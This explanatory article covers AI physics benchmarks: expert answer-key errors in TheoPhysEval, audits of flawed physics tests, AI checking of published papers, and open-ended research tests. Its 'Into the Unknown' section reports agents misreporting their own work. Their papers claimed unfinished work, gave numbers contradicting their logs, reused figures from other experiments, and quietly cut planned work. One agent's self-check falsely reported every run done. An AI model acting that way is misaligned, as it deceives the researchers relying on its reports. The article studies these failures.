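Chandra and colleagues describe the episode in three sentences in their paper and don't mention any argument with the models. They write that closer examination and consultation with the experts revealed "subtle errors in the original solutions", and that the corrected solution agreed with Astra's in every such case.

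Kagan-Kans credits Astra with finding the errors, while Raju credits the experts. Both could be right if Astra pointed to a step and the expert then confirmed that it was wrong.

Astra produced the disputed answers before it saw the human solutions, so seeing them did not give it an unfair second attempt. A model keeps information from one conversation to the next only if the software saves it or the company uses it in training.

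### How many answers changed

Neither Raju's post nor Kagan-Kans's article gives the number of corrected answers, and Chandra and colleagues mention only "several" problems when they discuss their results. The scores suggest about five. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so an initial score in the high eighties means 43 or 44 passes, and Kagan-Kans's "nearly 90%" suggests 44, compared with Astra's final 49.

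The number of expert errors could be slightly smaller than the rise in the score. The group changed the answer key to accept more answers on two problems whose prompts had left a convention open. If Astra failed either of those at first, that part of the rise didn't come from an expert's mistake. The first score may also have come from an earlier run than the final one. Astra's results differed on three problems between its runs with and without web search, so a rerun alone might change the score by a problem or two. Still, Raju attributes the rise to the experts' revisions, and five is the best single guess for the number of expert errors.

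Because the answer key had five errors, an agent that solved all 50 problems correctly would have scored 90%. Astra's first score was probably within one problem of that, but nobody could have known this without checking the key.

Five wrong answers would also mean that the experts got about 10% of their own problems wrong. No referee had seen these unpublished results, and some contributors may have taken less care over a test problem than over a paper, for which a co-author often repeats important calculations. Sous reports incorrect reference solutions in other physics tests too.

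### Karch's error and the others

Andreas Karch, an established theorist, admitted to Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his. He now runs his old papers through Astra to look for similar mistakes. The article doesn't identify the problem he got wrong or describe the error.

The public accounts are no more specific about the other corrections. Raju and his co-authors call the errors subtle, which could mean a missing factor of two, a bug in a program or a mistaken physical assumption. The type of error matters because an agent that spots a mistaken assumption has understood that part of the physics better than the specialist did, while spotting a missing factor takes only careful checking.

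One of the prompts shows how such an error can go unnoticed. In the first electronic structure problem, the solver calculates the energy levels of boron and magnesium atoms on a spatial grid. The prompt includes a warning that several natural ways of doing this give badly wrong energies that look normal, and that a finer grid can make them worse. The solver must therefore first test the program on a hydrogen-like ion, whose energy levels are known exactly. There is no sign that this problem was among the corrected ones, but a similar flaw in another calculation, without such a test, could easily produce an error that its author never noticed.

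### Checking only the disagreements

The group started its inquiry with answers that had been marked wrong because they didn't match the key. Neither Raju's post nor the paper's account of the corrections mentions a similar check of Astra's answers that did match. Those can also be wrong, if the expert and the agent made the same mistake. Rechecking only the mismatches can raise an agent's score but can't lower it.

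A made-up test of ten problems shows the effect:

| Case | Problems | First score | Score after rechecking mismatches | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and key both right | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Agent and key share the same wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent right, key wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent wrong, key right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The first score of 8 is correct only because the two errors in the key cancel out. Rechecking only the mismatches fixes the error that lowered the agent's score but not the one that raised it, so the new score is too high even though the key has fewer errors.

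In TheoPhysEval, Astra probably matched the key on about 44 problems from the start. A few of those matching answers could be wrong, but probably not many are wrong by coincidence. If the experts were wrong on 10% of the problems and Astra on 5%, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on an average of one problem in 200, or 0.25 in a set of 50. Even then, different mistakes would usually produce different numbers, so the answers would not match.

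Mistakes with a common source are more worrying. The expert and Astra could both have taken an error from the same paper, and the AI tools that some contributors used could have made the same mistake as Astra. Each shared error would make Astra's true score two points lower than its reported score, so three would lower it to 92%.

This risk is greater for some problems than for others. In the black-string problem, the contributor and the agent both start from equations in the 2021 paper, so an error in those equations could affect both of them. The risk is lower in one of the magnetism problems, which gives the solver a complete 6 × 6 matrix that depends on two variables. The main task is to find every point where the two middle eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of the matrix, here representing energies) are equal. The solver doesn't have to interpret a paper, and any two correct programs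 will give the same points.

The check was also less one-sided than in the made-up example, because the group tested five agents. If Opus's answer differed from a reference answer that Astra had matched, checking Opus's answer could have shown that Astra and the key were both wrong. There were many chances to find such errors, since at least one attempt failed on 40 of the 50 problems. The group examined some of these failures closely enough to explain what Opus and the weaker agents had done wrong. In the final results, no agent solved a problem that Astra had missed. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the failures the group traced to a definite mistake, which Chandra and colleagues do not report.

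A more direct check would be to give ten of the undisputed problems to specialists who had seen neither answer. This could take a month or more of expert time, since the black-string problem alone would have taken an outside expert several days without modern agents.

### Whether the experts gave in too easily

An expert who reads a confident argument against their own answer might simply accept it, but they are more likely to stop checking too soon. If they correct one mistake and the new result matches Astra's, they may take the match as proof that nothing else is wrong. Some experimental physicists guard against this by hiding the final number from themselves until they finish the analysis. None of the accounts mentions such a precaution. If Kagan-Kans has the procedure right, the group may already have had Astra's diagnosis when it went back to the experts.

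Even so, the experts probably did not abandon correct answers. An expert can check whether a sign in a calculation is wrong, no matter who pointed it out. And if the expert fixes a specific error and reruns the calculation, the new result is very unlikely to match Astra's to several digits unless both are right or both contain the same mistake.

This argument works only if the experts redid their calculations instead of just adopting Astra's number. Chandra and colleagues write in the paper that the experts corrected their solutions and that Astra's then turned out to be right, and Raju says that the experts found the errors. Both statements suggest that the experts redid the calculations.

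The experts had an interest in a high score. Of the paper's 35 authors, 32 contributed problems, and a score of 98% makes for a more striking paper than one of 88%. But every correction required a specialist to admit to colleagues that they had got their own problem wrong, which Kagan-Kans reports Karch doing "ruefully". For most academics, that embarrassment would probably outweigh the benefit of being one of 35 authors on a more striking paper.

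Anyone who doubts the corrections can also test them. The problems are in the paper's appendix, and the full prompts and evaluation settings are on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. A physicist with ordinary software could check the matrix problem in an afternoon, but other problems would take days, and the published accounts don't identify the corrected answers. With a list of the old and new answers and a line about each error, a sceptic would know which problems to check.

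Astra's headline score of 98% doesn't depend much on trusting the corrections. If about five answers changed, counting them all against Astra would lower its score to 88%. Excluding those five problems would leave the score at 98%, with 44 of 45 passed.

### How the corrections affected the other agents

With web search and the final key, Opus passed 46 of the 50 problems, Gemini 34, DeepSeek 27 and GLM 21. The only evidence of an earlier score for any of them is Raju's remark that Opus was close behind Astra at first. If Opus first scored around 85%, it gained about three problems, probably from the same corrections.

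That would mean Opus and Astra had independently reached the same answers on those problems, and that these differed from the experts' answers. Two agents from competing companies are unlikely to agree by chance on a number that is hard to guess, so their agreement would have been a strong sign that the answer key was wrong.

The final results give some support to the corrected answers. Across its runs with and without web search, Opus reached the accepted answer at least once on every problem except the inverse problem and the one about series for π. So unless the π problem was corrected, Opus reached every corrected answer at least once. This is weaker evidence than agreement from another human specialist would be, because models trained on the same literature can make the same mistakes.

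The weaker agents probably gained less from the corrections, which would have widened Astra's lead. If the corrected problems were of average difficulty, Gemini would have gained credit for three or four of them and GLM for about two. The real gains may have been smaller, since a problem that its own author got wrong is probably harder than average. An agent could also have lost a point on a corrected problem, but only if it had made the same mistake as the expert.

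### Did Astra become the ground truth?

The group had meant to use the human answers as the ground truth, or standard of correctness, for judging the AI. Tabarrok wrote that the AI's answers instead became the "ground truth for testing the experts".

A disagreement with Astra led the group to investigate, but the experts decided which answer was right, so the group did not literally treat Astra's answers as the ground truth. On the inverse problem, the group kept its own solution and Astra lost the point. The group also kept the two solvable problems that Astra called impossible when it had no web access.

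Astra's objections helped because they led the experts to errors that the experts could confirm for themselves. Its insistence alone was not good evidence, since a model that always stands by its answer will sometimes be right, and none of the accounts records how often a model insisted on something false.

Tabarrok is right that the test also measured the experts. If about five of their original answers were wrong, they would have scored about 45 out of 50 under the final key, compared with Astra's 49. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because rechecking only the answers on which they and Astra disagreed could raise Astra's score and lower theirs, but never the reverse. The experts had a large advantage in other ways, though, because they chose problems from their own fields and often started from their own earlier calculations, while Astra had to attempt problems from all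 11 themes.

On these figures, Astra disagreed with the answer key on about six problems and was right on five of them. A physicist whose result differs from Astra's on a similar calculation should therefore check their own work before assuming Astra is wrong.

Astra was much like a colleague who independently repeats a calculation. When two people get different results, at least one has made a mistake, and they have to check the steps to find out who. Few physicists could find a colleague willing to spend a day or more repeating a minor calculation, but Astra did it for a couple of dollars. The method is only useful if the two calculations are independent, so a physicist who uses Astra for both the original calculation and the check loses much of the benefit.

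## Audits of other physics tests and of published papers

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval in October. A month before the test appeared, physics had looked like one of AI's weaker subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32% on CritPt, a prominent test of 70 research-level challenges, and Sous wrote in mid-September that Astra did no better.

Like TheoPhysEval, CritPt uses new problems that physicists drew from their own research, with answers that are hard to guess and that a computer can check. At its release in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, scored about 4% without tools. TPBench, from earlier that year, has 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research, and the models of the time failed most of the research-level ones. The large improvement in models over the following year can't explain why one model would score 32% on one such test and 98% on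 another.

Most of the explanation is that the 32% was far too low.

### How experts reviewed the "wrong" answers

Sous and his colleagues, most of them at Yale, suspected the tests because physicists who used the models in their work reported much better results, so they audited six. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced exercises. All three draw on public material, so models may have seen some of the answers. Experts wrote the other three from scratch: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions), CMT-Benchmark (50 problems on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and magnets) and CritPt.

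For every test except CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol and collected the questions on which the test's own grader rejected all of the model's answers. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question and one at the rest. This left 250 of the 502 questions. Physics PhD students then read each question, the reference solution and the model's answer, and decided what had gone wrong. In 143 cases the question or the reference solution was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The remaining 12, just under 5%, were the model's own errors.

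Many of the grading errors were trivial. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but PHYBench's grader compares the way two formulas are written, and it gave the model zero. TheoPhysEval avoids this problem by asking for numerical answers.

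Some questions could not be answered. One in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three options, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. The model replied that the time could not be determined from the information given, while the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

Other questions were good, but their authors had made a small mistake. In one HLE-Physics question, an observer sees the same angle between every pair of four stars. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

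For two light rays with energies Eᵢ and Eⱼ, relativity makes EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) the same for all observers. It follows that all observers also agree on the ratio

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄)],

because each star's energy would appear once on the top and once on the bottom, and so cancels. The first observer sees equal angles, so the ratio is 1. For the second observer, 1 − cos θ₁₂ is 1 and 1 − cos θ₂₃ is 1 + √2/2. The answer is therefore 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

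GPT-5.6 Sol answered this question correctly. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The reviewer found that the question's author had derived the correct expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

### How reliable the count of 12 is

Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 cases. They chose the same label for 140, and a third review settled the other 56. One of the first two reviewers had blamed the model in 22 of those 56 cases, and neither had in the other 34. Even if all 22 had been counted as model errors, the model's errors would have come to at most 34, or 14% of the 250 cases, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the disagreements were settled.

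A more serious weakness is that the reviewers also read a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have biased both towards the same wrong label. The other 54 cases had only one reviewer.

The 5% is the share of rejected questions for which the model was at fault, not the model's overall error rate. The reviewers of HLE-Physics and PHYBench never saw a question that the model got wrong three times and right once, because a single accepted answer excluded it from review. On the corrected HLE-Physics, more than a fifth of the model's individual attempts still failed.

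### The corrected scores

The team used two measures. Mean@4 is the average accuracy over four attempts at each question, and pass@4 is the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in four attempts. A question that the model gets right only once in four attempts adds a quarter of a point to mean@4 and a full point to pass@4.

The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results as Sous and his colleagues report them. The CritPt score before the audit is an average over five attempts and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

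| Test | Questions before | Questions after | mean@4 before | mean@4 after | pass@4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

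Astra's 98% on TheoPhysEval is more fairly compared with the 87.5% on CritPt, the share of all attempts that were right (189 of 216). The 94.4% on CritPt is the wrong comparison because it counts the best of four attempts at each problem, while Astra had one attempt at each TheoPhysEval problem. Without an answer key, a physicist with four different answers would not know which one to keep.

The model solved 51 of the 54 CritPt problems at least once and failed the other three on all four attempts. If its failures had been random, with a 12.5% chance on each attempt, it would almost never have failed the same problem four times. Repeating the question therefore helps with some problems but not with those the model consistently gets wrong.

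### Why CritPt's official score was so low

CritPt's official solutions are secret and its grading service returns only a total score, so the specialists auditing it solved the problems themselves and compared the model's answers with their own. The team had enough experts for 56 of the 70 problems. It found defects in 21, repaired 19 and dropped two.

One of the repaired problems was to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes a lattice of tiny interacting magnets. The original wording did not include the Hamiltonian. Physicists describe such magnets either with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialist repaired the problem by writing out the Hamiltonian. Two TheoPhysEval prompts had the same kind of gap.

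These repairs made only a modest difference. On the original wording of the 56 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% under the team's own grading. The 14 unaudited problems can't explain the gap either. If the model had failed all of them, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the official figure.

The remaining possible explanations are the official grading, errors in the secret solutions, and differences in how the two groups ran the model. Sous's team ran it in Codex with tools, which may have helped. The team thinks the official grader probably rejected many correct answers, as the graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics did. This would also explain why Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, since a better model's score rises little if the grader rejects its correct answers. Outsiders can't confirm this without the official solutions or the marks for each problem.

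The new reference solutions could also contain mistakes. A single specialist handled each problem and could use AI tools, though the team required specialists to verify the results independently. As in TheoPhysEval, the answer key and the model could still share some errors.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of the CritPt problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts at each problem. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high score, and its corrected set differs from Yale's, but both groups found the official scores far too low.

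The corrected test is still hard for weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran without tools, scored 55% on the 54 problems. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 67% and 40%. Scores on TheoPhysEval have a similar spread, so a high score for the best model doesn't mean every current model would score well.

### What removing flawed questions does to a score

On HLE-Physics, the team removed flawed questions instead of repairing them. In the run that supplied the cases for review, the model solved 104 of the 202 questions, or 51%. The reviewers then removed 86 questions, all from the 98 it had failed. Removing them raises the score to 104 out of 116, or 90%, without a new run.

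Most of this increase may be deserved. Failing to match a wrong reference answer is not evidence against the model, and Sous and his colleagues note that the model's solution was correct in many of these cases. But the reviewers looked for flaws only where the model had failed, so they could not catch a wrong reference answer that the model had matched. The corrections to TheoPhysEval have the same limitation. The corrected scores in the table also come from new runs.

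CMT-Benchmark shows that a question can be flawed even when the grader accepts answers to it. Experts examined all 50 of its questions and found defects in 30, most of which they could repair. The model's original score was 61%, or 122 accepted answers in 200 attempts, four per question. At most 80 of those answers were to the 20 sound questions, so the grader had accepted at least 42 answers to defective ones. Many of these may still be right, since a solver can often guess an unstated convention.

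The HLE-Physics result also depends on how strict the reviewers were. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the same exam and judged 16 reference answers to be incorrect or unphysical. They dropped 11 questions during labelling because of problems such as loose wording or more than one defensible answer. Together these are about a quarter of their questions, while the Yale team rejected 43% of theirs. The two sets differ because Yeadon's group had already removed multiple-choice and recall-only questions.

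The score depends on how many questions were flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 108 of the 202 questions in the run that supplied the cases for review, counting the four correct answers that the grader had rejected. If 86 questions were flawed, the model solved 93% of the rest. If only a quarter were flawed, and the model failed all of those, it solved 71% of the rest.

Choosing the questions this way also favours GPT-5.6 Sol over the other models, because only questions it had failed could be removed. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from a quarter of a point to three points after the corrections, and some of that increase could come from the selection.

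The increase on CMT-Benchmark, from 61.0% to 87.2%, is more convincing. The experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it, and dropped only one. The team used the same grader before and after the repairs, which mostly added missing assumptions or corrected the reference answer.

### The errors that were real

On 45 questions across the six corrected tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in at most one of four attempts. The team looked for patterns in these failures.

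Sometimes the model did the hard part and then answered a slightly different question. In a problem about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory, it had to add three symmetry factors. It found all three correctly (48, 16 and 128) in every attempt, but then added their reciprocals.

It also overlooked special cases. One question is about electrons on a lattice and allows the rate at which they hop between sites to be zero. Electrons that can't move can't carry a current, so the system is not a superconductor in that case. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that it was.

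In another problem, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. Opus made a similar mistake in TheoPhysEval's vortex problem, where it borrowed the wrong starting conditions.

Smaller models seem to fail for more basic reasons. In *Physics* (2025), a university-level test, the most common problem in 173 wrong answers from the small model Qwen3.5-9B was a lack of knowledge. In 23% of the answers, the model used the wrong law or left out an effect that changed the result. Another 16% used the right physics but contained algebra mistakes.

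### Right answers with faulty reasoning

All of these tests grade the final answer, so a model could pass with a bad argument. Yeadon and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 HLE physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models then separately looked for the first false step in the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing whether the physicists or the AI models had proposed each label.

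Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. Most of these errors were harmless. In eight solutions, the model corrected the mistake or made it while trying an approach it later abandoned. In seven, the false statement was a side remark, and in another seven, a numerical or algebraic slip did not change the final answer.

Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. One problem was to count the eigenvalues (energy-like values) below 14 in a theory with an extra dimension. The model's argument that two of them had to be exactly equal was wrong. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

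Two in 154 is about 1.3%. At that rate, fewer than one of Astra's 49 correct answers in TheoPhysEval would rest on an invalid argument. This estimate is rough because it comes from older models and different questions. The rate for TheoPhysEval could well be lower, since most of its answers are harder to reach by luck.

In the same study, researchers asked eight models to find errors in the solutions and found that a wrong answer key can badly mislead an AI checker. Without a reference answer, the best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the solutions that contained an error and 4% of those that did not. Others did much worse, and one DeepSeek model flagged nearly every solution.

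The researchers then gave seven of the models a wrong reference answer and told them it was correct. The share of sound solutions that the models flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of these additional cases, the model blamed a correct intermediate step. When the wrong reference answer matched a faulty solution's own answer, Fable 5 flagged only 19% of the faulty solutions, compared with 83% when it had no reference answer.

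AI models often defer to an answer key, even when they could have found the error without it. Astra, however, disputed experts' solutions in TheoPhysEval. When using an AI to check a derivation, it is better to withhold the expected result at first.

### AI as a checker of published papers

Published papers have no answer key, so an AI that looks for errors in them must judge each step itself. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model at the time scored much above 21%. By December 2025, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues had built a checker on GPT-5 and were using it to count mistakes in published AI research (*To Err Is Human*, 2025).

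Andreas Karch told Kagan-Kans that he now checks one of his old papers a day with Astra, and that "pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say." Some of those comments may be trivial or wrong, so his remark doesn't mean that nearly every paper contains an error. Karch wrote the papers, so he can usually tell quickly whether an objection has merit. A false alarm takes up a little of his time, and nobody else sees it.

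Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, ran a much larger audit. He used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in astrophysics papers and announced that it had found 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of these errors are the AI's, not the astronomers'.

The announcement described an index of about 150,000 papers, 50,000 of which had been audited. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, points out that for most papers this audit was shallow. The software screened 50,269 papers for warning signs such as copied text, retractions, leftover notes and phrases typical of chatbots, and found very little. The 872 major errors come from a closer check of 659 papers, 200 of them chosen because they were the most cited, and average 1.3 per paper.

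Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first claim on the list is about a 2015 paper on how the heavy-element content of galaxies depends on their mass. Astronomers infer this content from a galaxy's light, and the result depends on the calibration method. Claude objected that the paper's simulations agree with observations only because the authors mixed calibrations for different periods of cosmic history.

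Torrey thought the claim that the simulations match the observations was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. He also found Claude's proposed correction hard to read, and said it relied too heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. He had little reason to defend the paper, since he co-wrote one of the papers that criticise its claim.

He checked only a few of the 872 claims, and he chose them because he knew the papers, so his review does not show how many are false. Still, the first item on a list of major errors should hold up when a specialist checks it briefly.

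Even a fairly careful checker can report many errors that aren't there. Suppose, using invented figures, that it examines 30 statements in each of 659 papers, or nearly 20,000 in total, and wrongly objects to 2% of them. It would report about 400 false errors, however good the papers are. A large count of reported errors therefore means little until someone has measured the rate of false alarms.

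The disputes over TheoPhysEval and the question about the four stars were much easier to resolve, because an expert could repeat the calculation to see which answer was right. A calculation can't settle whether a simulation matches observations well enough for an author to say so, because that depends on how large a discrepancy astronomers will accept.

Some of Handmer's claims are easier to check. The fourth item on the list concerns a 2018 paper on simulating exploding stars. Claude objected that the method does not conserve momentum exactly, although its authors say it does. A specialist could test this by running the method and comparing the total momentum before and after an explosion.

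Someone still has to check the errors claimed in Handmer's list. The experts who wrote the TheoPhysEval problems were part of the project and had only a handful of disputed answers to recheck, whereas Handmer's list covers papers by many authors who never agreed to take part. If each claim took a specialist one hour to check, the full list would take about 22 weeks of full-time work, and a random sample of 50 would take just over a week. If half of the sampled claims held up, the full list would probably contain roughly 310 to 560 real errors (36% to 64% of the claims).

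## Tests in which the agent must do open-ended research

Raju ruled out a second edition of TheoPhysEval because, he told Kagan-Kans, physicists have "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". He thinks open research can't serve as an evaluation.

Open-ended research tasks are hard to mark because they have no known answer and the agent must also decide what to do and when a result is good enough. Several groups have still built such tests. In the one closest to physics, Astra wrote 15 papers, and none met the required standard.

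### Ways to grade research without an answer key

The easiest way to test an agent on open-ended research is to give it a number to improve and let it choose the method. For example, nobody knows how accurate a language model trained on one chip for 40 hours could be, but a program can measure which of two attempts is better. Much of physics doesn't fit this scheme, because a question such as why a material conducts badly doesn't come with a number to improve.

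Another option is to base the test on a published paper that the agent can't see. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives agents the raw data and related literature for 40 such papers in ten fields. Experts wrote a marking scheme based on each paper. However, the model may have been trained on the paper, and an agent could lose marks for reaching a different but valid result.

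Journals and conferences already grade open-ended research through peer review. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* describes an online meeting in October 2025 for papers on which AI had done most of the work. AI agents reviewed the papers first, humans then assessed the top submissions, and the conference accepted 48 of 314.

Acceptance is weak evidence of quality, though. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

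Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a model's judgement on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The score is how often the model prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferences 77% of the time. Nobody carries out the proposals, so a high score doesn't show that the model can pick the ones that would work.

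Two tests from 2026 rely on scientists who know the question well. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists set conditions before any agent started work. In the "shadow evaluations", researchers reviewed an agent's attempt at a question they had already answered.

### Into the Unknown: the tasks

Welleck and his co-authors recruited ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The scientists chose 15 of their own papers and proposed an unpublished follow-up to each. The follow-ups had to be possible with code alone and worth publishing if done well. The scientists also listed the conditions that a successful paper must meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed instructions and marking schemes, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

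The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and instructions listing every condition. It had to return a new paper with its code and logs.

Six of the 15 tasks are in physics, with four on quantum computing and two on plasmas (gases of charged particles). One plasma task concerns laser beams that exchange energy where they cross. Physicists can simulate this by following large numbers of particles, or predict it with a simpler theory. The agent had to map the conditions under which the theory stops matching the simulations and find which of the theory's assumptions fails first. In one quantum task, the agent had to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before it gives a wrong answer.

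These tasks leave the agent far more to decide than the problems in TheoPhysEval do. The agent must choose which cases to simulate, decide what counts as a mismatch, and recognise when it has enough evidence. But all six depend on numerical simulation, so they provide little information about research that consists mainly of derivations. The other nine tasks are in chemistry, materials science, machine learning, imaging and colour perception.

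Nine agents attempted every task and produced 135 papers. The agents had web access and no time limit, and six of the tasks came with eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

### Into the Unknown: the results

A paper had to meet three conditions, each made up of many items, and it had to pass every item. Integrity required the paper to describe the work honestly and take its numbers from the agent's own records. Completeness required the agent to supply everything asked for, including files such as a plan written before the experiments. Sufficiency required the work to reach the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

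None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. None was sufficient, 114 failed on integrity, and only one, by Astra, was both honest and complete.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Other items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
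| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The result of zero depends heavily on the rule that a paper must pass every item. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) analysed the published verdicts, and its counts imply about 18 integrity items and 60 others per paper. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of those 60 would pass them all only about 5% of the time. The chance would be around one in 50,000 at Astra's rate of 83.6%. Failures tend to cluster in the same papers, which raises the chance of a paper passing every item, but zero was still by far the most likely result.

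Astra does better if a paper can pass by meeting 90% of the items, but only four of its 15 papers then pass on sufficiency, compared with 13 on integrity and eight on completeness. Astra missed the scientific targets in nine papers and failed on the other six for other reasons, such as inadequate records or analysis.

### What went wrong in the papers

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and the code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, many of them the same ones, the numbers contradicted the agent's records, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not finished. Many of the discrepancies were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

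Outright invention seems to have been less common. Alfaqeeh's group checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results that the records did not support. Of these, 47 matched a number in the agent's files for a different experiment or quantity. For example, one paper reported a fidelity (how close a quantum state is to the intended one) of 0.9992 for its new method. That was the score of the older method it was supposed to be compared with, which a reader could not have known without the files.

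Welleck's team read the full records of 64 runs to see how such errors survived. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched them. It then built its completeness check from the same faulty list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done. In 34 runs the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway, and in 21 it reduced the amount of work without saying so.

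Astra made a similar mistake in TheoPhysEval when, without web access, it stopped early on solvable problems. The worst outcome there was a wrong answer, but in a research paper the same habit can produce a conclusion that only appears to be supported.

### Whether to trust the judge

The judge was also GPT-6 Astra. It graded each paper four times, and the majority verdict counted. Welleck's team compared its verdicts with those of the scientists on papers by three other agents. The judge agreed in all 41 cases where a scientist commented on whether a paper had achieved its aim. It agreed less often on broader weaknesses (about 80%) and on scientific quality (about 69%). Because this comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it mainly shows that the judge catches real faults and gives much less evidence of how often it finds faults that aren't there.

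A model that grades its own papers might also favour them. To test the judge, Alfaqeeh's group had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. Opus passed 12, while the official judge had passed six, but Opus also found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest by a wide margin. Self-preference therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's lead, though the number of papers that pass depends a lot on the judge.

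The headline result that no paper met all three conditions is not completely certain. In a separate check, Welleck's team had Opus 5.5 grade 52 papers four times each. For one paper, the four gradings differed on whether it met all three conditions, so Opus 5.5 must have passed it at least once.

### The shadow evaluations

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a test with human judges. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, one question per agent. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's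 paper as if for the conference.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for something less ambitious. The agent working on personality traits had set aside 42 hours for exploration but committed to an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

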